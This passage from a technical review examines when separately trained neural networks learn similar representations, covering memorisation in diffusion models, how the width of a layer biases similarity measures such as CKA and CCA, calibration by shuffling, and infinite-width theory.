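Larger starting weights do make the seed matter, because a student keeps its starting weight along any axis with λ = 0. But even this doesn't reproduce the 2018 result. Take a linear student without a hidden layer at α = 0.5, with starting weights of variance 1. If the answers are noiseless with variance 1, the fitted part of the weights has an average square of 0.5 per dimension and the leftover starting weights add another 0.5, so two copies correlate at 0.5. If the answers are pure noise with the same variance, the fitted part has an average square of 1 and the leftover part is still 0.5, so the correlation is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Memorising takes larger weights, and since both copies memorise the same thing,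 they end up more alike than copies that learned the true rule, which is the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues found.

The linear model explains why networks trained on different samples of the same task can agree, and why errors that differ between samples make them less similar. It doesn't explain how the seed could lead two networks to memorise the same labels differently, which has to be studied in nonlinear networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which also divides representations into signal, bias and noise, objects to linear networks on similar grounds, because after training they amount to a single layer and so miss the effects of depth and architecture. Umar and Laio acknowledge that their formula also leaves out hidden width. When Umar and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on the same noisy labels and changed only the starting weights, the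 networks' hidden layers still became less similar near the interpolation threshold, where linear students started near zero would have agreed completely.

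## Memorisation and agreement in diffusion models

Like the linear students, image generators with millions of weights can memorise the same data and still agree. Generators have no labels to randomise, so memorising here means reproducing the training images.

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. In training, it receives an image with random noise added and estimates the clean original, with the squared error as its loss. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best estimate is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves step by step towards its estimate of the clean image. If the network minimises its training loss perfectly, it averages over only the training images. Once little noise is left, only the nearest training image is a plausible original, so the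 process ends on a copy of it. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) points out that a diffusion model can therefore create something new only if it has not minimised its training loss perfectly.

### Two denoisers trained on different faces

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 celebrity photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They first removed near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95), because a face present in both sets could make the networks agree for a trivial reason. They then started both networks from the same noise and compared the results.

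With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of images from its own set, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble any image in either training set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues report the similarities as distributions, without averages. As the training sets grew, the cosine similarity between the two networks' images moved towards 1, while each image became less similar to its nearest training image. Even with 100,000 images, the two networks' paths from some starting noise separated about halfway and led to different faces. Pairs of smaller networks, with 700,000 weights each, also generated nearly identical images of bedrooms after training on separate sets of 20,000 photographs.

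Limited capacity is part of the reason. The face network had 7.6 million weights, while 100,000 images of this size contain 640 million pixels. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a network must grow with its training set to represent the memorising solution, while a much smaller network can represent the true one. But being unable to memorise doesn't explain why both networks learn the same alternative solution.

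Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement to simple statistics that the two training sets share. They trained a convolutional network and a Transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and all four networks generated similar images from the same noise. They compared these with the best linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images. Along a principal component with variance λ, it multiplies the noisy picture's deviation from the mean by

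λ / (λ + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1, a component with λ = 4 keeps 80% of its size and one with λ = 0.01 keeps about 1%. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so their linear denoisers are almost identical, and the images these generate look much like the networks' own.

When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the two sets had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less. This is good evidence that shared statistics are necessary for agreement, but they don't explain all of it. Images closer to the linear prediction were more consistent between the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in consistency between images.

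The networks also share a bias towards certain solutions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoisers represent a picture using wave-like patterns that follow its contours. In one test, they rearranged the pixels of every training face in the same random way. An ideal denoiser would do just as well, because it could undo the rearrangement, but the trained network did much worse. It still used wave-like patterns suited to the original faces, although less cleanly. Such a bias can lead two networks to fill the gaps in their data in the same way, like the bias towards simple rules in the example with three-bit inputs.

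### Agreement before memorisation begins

Two studies from 2025 followed diffusion models during training and found that even networks large enough to memorise generalise first. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same noise at many points during training. At first, the two models' images were nearly identical. When memorisation began, the images started to diverge, and each model's images became steadily more similar to its own training set.

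The data and architecture stayed the same throughout, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the early agreement. However, the early images weren't fully convincing faces. Favero and colleagues then used an artificial grammar to check exactly which rules a model had learned. They trained two models on 1,024 strings each, about a tenth of the number needed to learn all the rules. The models agreed closely until memorisation began, although neither had learned the deepest rules. Models trained on different data can therefore agree without having learned the task completely.

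In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how the two stages depend on the amount of data. They trained a network with 4 million weights on face datasets of different sizes. The network generated good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, so doubling the dataset doubled the number of steps before it began. Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in image models with about 500 million weights and in models that generate text.

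Bonnaire and colleagues found the same proportionality when every training step used the whole training set, so it can't be explained by the network seeing each image less often when the set is larger. Favero and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on kernel regression, a simplified model. To memorise an image, the network must learn a correction that applies only to pictures very close to it. With n training images, only 1/n of the data supports that correction, so learning it takes time proportional to n. All the images support the features they have in common, so the time needed to learn these doesn't depend on n. This resembles the gradient calculation for classifiers, in which only shared patterns add up.

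In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling a network's width, measured in channels, halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the time before memorisation began. After the same number of training steps, a wide network may therefore already be memorising while a narrow one still generalises.

### Disagreement about small amounts of noise

Generating from pure noise mostly tests whether two networks agree on the broad structure of an image. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) replicated the experiment with separate sets of faces, both with the original type of denoiser and with two other training objectives. They then added different amounts of noise to 200 clean images and compared the directions in which two networks moved each image.

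With strong noise (σ = 1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), two networks, each trained on 100,000 images, moved the pictures in nearly the same direction. At σ = 0.001, the cosine similarity of the directions was only 0.55, so the networks hadn't learned the same function at every noise level. A similarity of 0.55 is still far above chance, because two random directions in a space of 6,400 pixels typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

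The disagreement may matter little, because the networks are poor at removing such faint noise. At σ = 0.05, denoising barely brought a picture closer to the original, and at lower noise levels it moved the picture further away. The networks could therefore share most of what they have learned about faces and differ mainly in their errors. Wang and colleagues' linear theory also predicts that differences between training sets affect fine detail when the noise is low, and that fine detail takes more examples to learn.

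The difference between noise levels was sharper for networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer. Their directions were almost unrelated at σ = 0.01 and below, but agreed much better at σ = 0.2 and above. Networks that have memorised different faces can still share the broad structure of a face.

### Agreement between models that memorise the same images

In all these experiments, the networks that memorised had different images to memorise. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind the random-label test) compared models trained on the same images. Each model generated one image from each of the same 10,000 noise samples. Two images generated from the same noise counted as a match if a network built to detect copied images gave them a similarity above 0.6. Among seven models trained on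 CIFAR-10, with different architectures and training methods, even the least similar pair of models produced matching images for 70% of the noise samples.

They then varied the size of the training set and of the networks. Agreement was high when the training set was large enough for the models to generalise and when it was so small that they only reproduced training images, but lower in between. Diffusion models that memorise can therefore agree closely, unlike the classifiers that Morcos and colleagues trained on random labels.

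The reason is that a finite training set has exactly one best denoiser. Let the training images be x₁, …, x_n, and let f(y) be the network's estimate for a noisy picture y. Apart from a constant factor, the contribution of y to the training loss is

g₁‖f(y) − x₁‖² + … + g_n‖f(y) − x_n‖², with g_i = exp(−‖y − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

Here g_i is proportional to the probability density that adding noise to x_i produces y. As a function of f(y), this sum is a bowl with a single lowest point. Setting its gradient to zero gives

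f*(y) = (g₁x₁ + … + g_n x_n) / (g₁ + … + g_n)

In principle, Gaussian noise can turn any training image into any picture, so every g_i is positive. The loss therefore determines the best output for every possible input, not only for the training images. The formula does not include the starting weights, so the seed cannot affect the outputs of a network that reaches this optimum.

A case with one-pixel images shows how the formula works. The training set of model A consists of the pixel values 0 and 1, and that of model B of 0.1 and 0.8. Both receive a noisy pixel with value 0.6:

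| Noise, σ | Best estimate, model A | Best estimate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With strong noise, both estimates are close to the average of the training values, which is similar in the two sets. With weak noise, each model returns its nearest training value, and the difference between the estimates grows from about 0.06 to 0.20. Pavlova and Wei found the same pattern in networks trained on few images. A second copy of model A would have the same column as the first, whatever its seed.

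Zhang and colleagues also generated images with the formula. When the training set was small enough, the trained networks' images closely matched the formula's, so the networks had come near the optimum. However, this is agreement in function only. The formula doesn't specify what the hidden layers do, so two networks could compute it with different internal representations.

The formula also doesn't explain why models trained on large datasets agree. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that these models' estimates don't match the formula, and that if they did, the models would only produce copies of their training data. In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) add that better models follow the formula more closely in some regions of the input space but depart from it in others. Where models depart from it, their agreement has to come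 from shared data statistics and shared inductive biases.

### Why classifiers have more freedom

An ordinary classifier's loss depends only on its outputs on the training images, so the starting weights can influence its outputs on other images. Training also leaves room for variation in image generators other than diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between separately trained GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of generator that also turn random numbers into images. Wang and colleagues point out that any rotation of the random numbers in these models leaves the range of images unchanged but changes which image each set of numbers produces.

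Networks can therefore memorise without diverging. They diverge when they memorise different examples, as the face models did, or when the objective doesn't determine how they behave away from the training examples, as with classifiers trained on random labels. Data augmentation constrains that behaviour only slightly, because the altered copies cover a tiny part of the space of possible images. This may be why it didn't make Gu and Tresp's memorising networks more similar.

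One could test this explanation by training classifiers on random labels while adding Gaussian noise of many strengths to the images. The best probability for each class would then be the sum of the g_i for the training images with that label, divided by the sum of all the g_i. There is again only one best answer for each input and noise level, so copies that came close to it should agree even on unseen images.

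## Experiments on width and the bias of the similarity measure

In several experiments, wide copies of a classifier were more similar to each other than narrow ones, although extra units ought to give copies even more room to differ. Part of this effect could be an artefact, because some similarity measures give wide layers higher scores even when the layers have nothing in common.

### The 2018 width sweep

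Morcos and colleagues trained five copies of their eleven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at each of thirteen widths. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the convolutional layers had about 490,000 weights in the narrowest networks and about 381 million in the widest.

The researchers expected wider networks to converge to more similar solutions because of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin had proposed shortly before. It holds that a large network trains well because it probably contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. If large networks tend to contain the same lucky subnetwork, they should converge to similar solutions. The width sweep didn't test this explanation directly, because nobody looked for the subnetworks.

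The researchers compared the last convolutional layer, which had 128 filters in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. To keep the number of columns equal, they drew 128 filters at random from each network and calculated the PWCCA distance between the samples. They did this for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights:

| Average distance | Narrowest networks | Widest networks |
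|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.67 | about 0.63 |
| After training | about 0.47 | about 0.28 |

Wide networks were slightly more similar to each other even before training, but this effect levelled off beyond about 1,000 filters. Training reduced the distance by 0.20 in the narrowest networks and by 0.35 in the widest, so most of the width effect arises during training.

Sampling 128 filters should exaggerate the distance between wide networks, as Morcos and colleagues note. The sample is the whole layer in the narrowest networks but only one filter in 28 in the widest. If a wide layer has many more than 128 independent directions, even two samples from the same network won't match perfectly. This bias makes the fall in distance to 0.28 more convincing.

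Cosine and Euclidean distance showed no effect of width, just as they had shown no effect of the labels. The sweep has two important limits. It covers only one layer, and the wide networks were also more accurate, so it can't separate the effects of width and accuracy.

### Early layers need fewer filters

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with linear CKA at every layer. Their networks had eight convolutional layers with the same number of filters in each. They trained ten copies at each width and compared them on the CIFAR-10 test images. As the width increased, CKA between copies approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths for early layers than for late ones.

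The size of the filters may explain this. A filter in the first layer receives a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour values each, or 27 numbers. However many filters the layer has, they all compute weighted sums of the same 27 numbers (before the ReLU), so a few dozen filters may capture nearly all the information in the patch. A filter in a late layer responds to a much larger part of the picture and can combine many earlier features, so there are more ways for two narrow networks to learn different features.

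Kornblith and colleagues also found that most networks were more similar to other networks of their own width than to the widest ones. If a narrow network learned the wide network's solution plus random errors of its own, it would be closer to the wide network, which doesn't have those errors, than to another narrow network with different errors. The opposite result suggests that networks of a given width share something that wider networks don't have.

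### Large networks with little data

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) found an exception to the width effect. Networks that were very wide or very deep for the size of their training set contained a long block of consecutive layers with almost identical representations. This block was unique to each training run, although layers outside it often resembled layers in other networks. With less training data, the block appeared in smaller networks too.

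Inside the block, a single principal component accounts for much of the variance, and each layer passes it on to the next. Because CKA depends mainly on the directions with the most variance, two copies with different dominant components get a low score even if they are similar in other directions. The copies may therefore be more similar in their lower-variance directions than their CKA scores suggest.

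Even so, the exception means that adding units makes copies more alike only while the training set is large enough for the network, at least in the layers that form the block and when similarity is measured with CKA. Morcos and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 training set and compared only the last convolutional layer, so their comparison of widths couldn't have revealed a block in the middle of the network.

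### Outputs and representations on synthetic data

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study width in terms of the networks' outputs. Their models represent each input x as a vector f(x) of M numbers and each label y as a vector g(y) of the same length, and give each label a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Ordinary classifiers have this form, with f(x) as the last hidden layer.

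A known theorem states that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span all M dimensions, then their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues prove that models with nearly the same probabilities need not have nearly the same representations.

An example with M = 2 and six classes shows why. The label vectors have length ρ and are evenly spaced around a circle, and each image's representation has length 1 and points towards the label vector of its class. The neighbouring classes are 60 degrees away, so each is exp(−ρ/2) times as probable as the correct class. This ratio is 0.37 when ρ = 2, but only 0.00005 when ρ = 20. A second network can arrange the classes around the circle in a different order. When ρ is large, both networks give nearly all the probability to the correct class,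 so the order hardly affects the outputs. But for many orders, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

Similarly, some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had clearly different representations, although they performed about equally well and gave high probability to the same labels.

Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance between models, based on how their log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. Taking logarithms preserves the difference between a probability of one in 20,000 and one in a billion, which barely affects the usual divergences. If two models are close by this distance, their representations must be similar up to an invertible linear map. In experiments on synthetic data, the distance between wider networks was smaller on average and varied less from pair to pair, and their representations were more similar.

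This result is useful for the width question mainly because the distance compares output probabilities, and the number of outputs equals the number of classes, whatever the width of the hidden layers. However, the experiment used synthetic data, and the CIFAR-10 result shows that good classifiers can still differ considerably internally.

### Why unrelated wide layers look alike

Gröger and colleagues object to comparing networks of different widths because many similarity scores go up as a layer gets wider, even if the two layers are unrelated.

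For CKA, one can see this from the tables of dot products between inputs. Take two unrelated layers with d units each and n inputs, and let every activation be an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each table has two kinds of entries:

- The n entries on the diagonal are dot products of an input with itself. They are all close to d.
- The other entries, about n² of them, are dot products of two different inputs. They are positive or negative at random, and their average square is d.

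The numerator of CKA adds up the products of matching entries. Away from the diagonal, the products are as often negative as positive and roughly cancel. On the diagonal they are all positive and add up to n·d². The squared entries of either table add up to n·d² + n²·d. Dividing the first sum by the second gives

CKA ≈ n·d² / (n·d² + n²·d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers score 0.09 if they have 100 units each and 0.5 if they have 1,000. The score is above zero because every input resembles itself in both tables. Using more inputs reduces the problem, and layers of 1,000 units would score only 0.02 with 50,000 inputs. When n is much larger than d, the formula is close to d/n, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derive from the covariances between units.

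Layers that share something get inflated scores too. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that each mix a common random part with a private one. If the common part accounts for a share ρ of the variance, CKA would be ρ² with unlimited inputs. With n inputs, the same calculation as before gives

CKA ≈ (ρ² + d/n) / (1 + d/n)

For ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 inputs, the scores are as follows:

| Units per layer | Unrelated layers | Layers with half their variance in common |
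|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The layers in the last column have the same proportion in common at every width, but their CKA approaches 1 as width grows, so a graph of these scores would look like convergence. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score reaches 1 in the limit of infinite width when the number of inputs is fixed.

### How many directions a layer really uses

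The formula assumes that all units are independent and equally strong, so that every added unit brings a new direction. The units of a real layer often respond to similar things. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a layer's principal components, the same derivation works with the effective number of directions in place of d:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose a layer of 1,000 units has ten components with variance 1 and 990 with variance 0.01. D is then about 39. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of this kind would score about 0.04 instead of 0.5. Extra units that only repeat existing directions don't raise the chance similarity.

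The number of units in a layer therefore sets only an upper limit on the bias, which also depends on the activations. Kornblith and colleagues found that two copies of a network shared far fewer strong directions than a layer has units. In the average-pooling layer just before the output, they shared about ten, which is the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This doesn't determine D, because the remaining directions also count, but it suggests that the formula for independent units can greatly overstate the bias.

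This doesn't help measures based on CCA, because after whitening, low-variance directions add as much to the chance correlations as high-variance ones. For two unrelated layers of d units compared on n inputs, the average squared canonical correlation is about d/n, because a random direction in n dimensions has on average d/n of its squared length in any given d-dimensional subspace. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, PWCCA rose towards its maximum once the number of units reached the number of inputs. SVCCA barely changed with width, but their version keeps a fixed number of principal components.

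Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids the problem: with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, its chance level is about 0.01 at any width.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum. They estimate the chance similarity from the activations themselves:

1. Compute the score s for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one layer, so that its response to one image is paired with the other layer's response to a different image, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
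3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. If s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report 0.

Shuffling leaves each layer's width and the strength of its directions unchanged. It breaks only the pairing of inputs, so any similarity that remains is due to chance. The last step rescales the range between τ and 1 so that a perfect match still scores 1.

In the example with half the variance in common, the correction recovers the right value, ρ² = 0.25. At 1,000 units the raw score is 0.625 and the threshold is close to 0.5, so the calibrated score is about 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. It is also about 0.25 at 100 and 10,000 units, so the apparent convergence disappears.

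Another correction, specific to CKA, sets the diagonal entries of the tables to zero and adjusts the remaining sums. Gröger and colleagues found that the corrected scores closely matched their calibrated ones.

Shuffling doesn't remove the similarity that two networks have merely because they receive the same images. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero at every width they tried. But this result must depend on the inputs, because a wide layer of random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two such layers will both place similar photographs close together. Detecting this similarity, which is real but not learned, requires a comparison with untrained networks, such as the one in the 2018 sweep.

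### What survives between different models

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared twelve language models with seventeen vision models (204 pairs), using 1,024 images and their captions. The ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. The formula for independent units gives a chance similarity of 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest.

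Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. This also inflates the measured similarity, because the highest of many chance scores is larger than the average one, and models with more layers have more pairs. To estimate how high the maximum would be by chance, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the images, using the same shuffle for all layers, and took the maximum after each shuffle.

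They then calculated how strongly the similarity scores were correlated with the ability of the language models, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with the diagonal correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes score | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance. The trend towards greater similarity in better models largely disappeared, but only for measures that use the whole table of distances or dot products. For ordinary CKA, the trend became much weaker but did not vanish, since a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. The result in the second row is clearer. The diagonal correction removes the effect of width from each comparison but not the effect of picking the best pair of layers, and no trend remained once calibration had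 removed that effect too.

Gröger and colleagues conclude from these results that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. Either difference could explain why only neighbour overlap kept its trend.

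To separate them, they introduced a measure that ignores distances but that they still regard as global. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For unrelated representations, it should average 2/n at any width, which is about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. On the same kinds of vision and language models, the calibrated score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

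The new measure may not be very global. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in each tree connect an input to its nearest neighbour. Much of the near-perfect correlation may therefore come from measuring the same links twice.

The second half of their test is more convincing. You and colleagues kept the shared links but gave each a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed on its length:

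weight = exp(−|ln a − ln b| / t)

Here a and b are the lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and t sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1 and 0.39 at t = 0.1, but only 0.00007 at t = 0.01. Stricter settings necessarily lower the scores, and at t = 0.01 less than 6% of the original similarity remained for both neighbours and trees. More importantly, both measures also increased less with model size. Larger models are therefore more similar in which inputs they group together, but this trend weakens when the distances between inputs must also match.

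These studies compare models with different architectures and training data, usually one copy of each, so they can't show how width affects the similarity between copies of the same network. Chance also makes up much of their raw scores, because different models have little in common. The correction matters less for copies of one network, whose scores are near 1. Even with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.90.

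### Chance similarity in the width experiments

The 2018 sweep remains credible. Chance correlations in CCA depend on the number of columns and the number of images, and Morcos and colleagues sampled 128 columns at every width. They don't state how many training images they used for the comparison, but if they used the same number at every width, the chance level didn't change.

Without sampling, chance alone could have raised the similarity by about as much as the measured increase, which was from 0.53 to 0.72. With 50,000 images, the typical canonical correlation between unrelated layers (the square root of d/n) is 0.05 for 128 filters and 0.27 for 3,584.

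As a second check, the researchers made the same comparison between untrained networks of the same widths. Any effect of width on the measure itself should also appear in these networks, but the distance between them fell by only 0.04. The much larger fall in the trained networks must therefore come mostly from what they learned.

Kornblith and colleagues' experiment is harder to judge, because the bias would also make CKA approach 1. They compared networks on 10,000 test images. If each filter contributes one column, as in the 2018 study, the bias would bring the score at most about 9% closer to 1 as the network went from a few filters to 1,000, which is far too little to explain the result.

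The bias could be larger if every filter contributes a column for each position in the image. For 64 filters at full resolution, which give 65,536 columns, the formula for independent units gives a chance similarity of 0.87. The early layers cover 1,024 positions and the last ones 64 or fewer, so the bias would become large in the early layers at smaller widths and could make them seem to converge with fewer filters than the late layers. But neighbouring positions in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the effective number of directions must be far lower than the number of columns.

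Two of Kornblith and colleagues' results suggest that chance isn't the main cause of the high scores. In a different set of networks, with 96 and 192 filters per layer, trained copies were much more similar to each other than to untrained networks of the same size. If high scores came mainly from width, comparisons with the untrained networks should have scored high too, unless the untrained networks' activations had far fewer effective directions.

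The comparison with the widest networks is also hard to explain by chance. For unrelated layers of different widths, the expected CKA is the geometric mean of the chance levels for the two widths. With 10,000 inputs and independent units, two layers of 100 units score 0.01 and two layers of 1,000 units score 0.09, so a pair with one of each scores 0.03. Chance alone would therefore make narrow networks look more similar to the widest networks than to each other, but Kornblith and colleagues generally found the reverse.

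Neither argument shows how large the bias is. To know whether the full width effect remains after calibration, one would need to compare how fast 1 − s and 1 − τ fall as the networks get wider. If the raw score s rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while the threshold τ rises from 0.09 to 0.50, the calibrated score still rises, from 0.67 to 0.80. If the raw score only reaches 0.83, the calibrated score stays about the same, at 0.66, and the whole effect is an artefact.

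This objection doesn't apply to the block structure in large networks, because Nguyen and colleagues used CKA with the diagonal correction. Even without the correction, chance similarity would make wide networks look more alike, so it couldn't explain why some very wide networks look different from one another.

The bias probably doesn't affect the synthetic experiment either. The output distance doesn't involve hidden units, and the theory behind the representation result requires more labels than dimensions in the layer being compared. With ten classes, for example, that layer can have at most nine units, however wide the earlier layers are. CKA between two unrelated nine-unit layers would be about 0.01 on 1,000 inputs.

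Gröger and colleagues tested the effect of width on real networks, using two families of pretrained vision models of different sizes. With 1,024 images, the threshold τ had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two models being compared. This confirms that chance similarity grows with width in trained networks as well as in simulations with independent units. But the models within a family also differ in depth, and the test didn't compare several copies at each width, so it doesn't show whether wide copies still agree more after the correction.

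Kornblith and colleagues' sweep would be a good place to test this. It already has ten copies at each width, and calibration needs only their activations. Gröger and colleagues' 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds for each pair of layers on one ordinary graphics card. Adding untrained copies at every width would show how much of the similarity left after calibration comes from the images alone.

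## Why wide networks depend less on their starting weights

The best explanation so far for why wide trained copies are more alike is statistical. CKA compares layers by their kernels, which are tables of similarities between inputs. A layer's kernel is an average over its units, and an average over many random draws varies little from one set of draws to the next.

### The averaging argument

Let φ_i(x) be the activation of unit i on input x. In a layer of N units, the kernel entry for inputs x and x′ is

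Φ(x, x′) = (φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φ_N(x)φ_N(x′)) / N

When the weights are random, each term is an independent draw from the same distribution. If a single term has standard deviation s, the average of N terms has variance s²/N and standard deviation s/√N.

Take ReLU units whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and compare an input with itself. Each term is then the square of a ReLU's output, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25. Two widths give the following results:

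| Units | Mean of the entry | Variance between seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.0195 | 0.140 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.0012 | 0.035 |

With 64 units, the entry typically misses its mean by 28%. With sixteen times as many units, it misses by 7%.

The same errors lower the CKA between two copies. If each copy's table equals a common table plus independent errors of relative size ε, their CKA is about 1/(1 + ε²). If ε² is 0.25 at 64 units, CKA is 0.80. At 1,024 units, ε² would be 0.016 and CKA would be 0.98. CKA rises here because both tables approach the common table, not because of the chance similarity between unrelated layers.

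Wide networks have many more possible sets of units than narrow ones, but nearly all random sets have similar averages. In the same way, a thousand coin tosses can come out in vastly more ways than ten can, but the share of heads varies much less.

Training could undermine this argument by making the units dependent on one another, because the change in each unit's weights depends on the network's error, which depends on all the other units. In a suitably scaled wide network, however, the output is an average over many units, so it barely differs between runs. A unit that starts with given weights therefore follows nearly the same path in every run. Two runs start with different samples of weights and move them along the same paths, so they end with different samples from the same population of trained units.

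Averaging works less well if a few units produce most of the layer's output, because the effective number of random draws is then small no matter how wide the layer is.

### Three infinite-width limits

Theorists make this precise by letting the width grow without bound. They have studied three limits, which differ in whether the network trains and whether its hidden features change.

Simon and colleagues recount that the earliest work covered only untrained networks. The starting weights have to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the layer width, so that signals neither vanish nor explode as the layers get wider. The network's outputs then follow a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by the kernel of the last hidden layer.

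In the infinite-width limit, untrained networks with different seeds have the same kernel but compute different functions. If the kernel entry for an input with itself is 0.5, the output on that input has a standard deviation of about 0.71 across seeds.

The second limit describes what happens when one trains these networks with the usual scaling. Each weight moves so little that the hidden features stay as they were, but the many tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines this change. Its entry for two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights:

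K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how far a training step on input x′ moves the network's output on input x. At infinite width, the NTK doesn't depend on the random seed and stays constant throughout training.

The starting output still matters, because two copies of a network can have identical hidden kernels and fit the training data exactly, yet give different outputs on a test input. Suppose there is one training input, with target 1, and one test input. K is 1 between the training input and itself and 0.6 between the two inputs, so whenever training moves the output on the training input, the test output moves 0.6 times as far. One copy starts with outputs of 0.5 (training) and −0.2 (test), so its test output ends at −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. The other starts with −0.3 and 0.4, so its test output ends at 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.18.

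The third limit, called the mean-field limit or the maximal-update parameterisation (µP), lets infinitely wide networks learn features. This limit involves dividing the last layer's sum by N instead of √N, and multiplying the learning rate by N so that the output still changes at a normal speed. The hidden units then have to move further to produce the same change in output. Going from 100 units to 10,000 makes hidden activations change ten times more slowly with the usual scaling, but doesn't affect their speed with µP.

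Dividing by N also shrinks the starting output towards zero as the width grows, which removes the seed's influence on the final output in the second limit. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) describes all of training in the third limit by kernels of activations and gradients at pairs of time points. These kernels are deterministic, and they fix the distribution of activations in each layer, the changing NTK and the network's predictions.

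| Limit | Hidden features | Same for every seed | Still depends on the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | untrained | kernels, distribution of outputs | the outputs themselves |
| Neural tangent kernel | stay as they started | kernels, the change that training makes for a given starting output | the starting output and what remains of it on unseen inputs |
| Mean-field or µP | learned | kernels throughout training, distribution of activations, outputs | which unit learns which feature |

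Only the third limit could explain the 2018 width sweep, in which training made wide copies much more similar to each other. In the first two limits, the hidden layers never change, so copies would be exactly as similar after training as before.

The sweep doesn't follow the third limit exactly either. Morcos and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with its default learning rate at every width, whereas µP adjusts the size of the updates to the width. The limit is a simplified model of those networks, and we need experiments to judge how well it describes them.

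### The Gaussian-process explanation of the 2018 sweep

Morcos and colleagues based one of their two explanations on Gaussian processes. They argued that if every unit is a draw from the same Gaussian process, the CCA distance between copies of the network should go to zero as the number of units increases.

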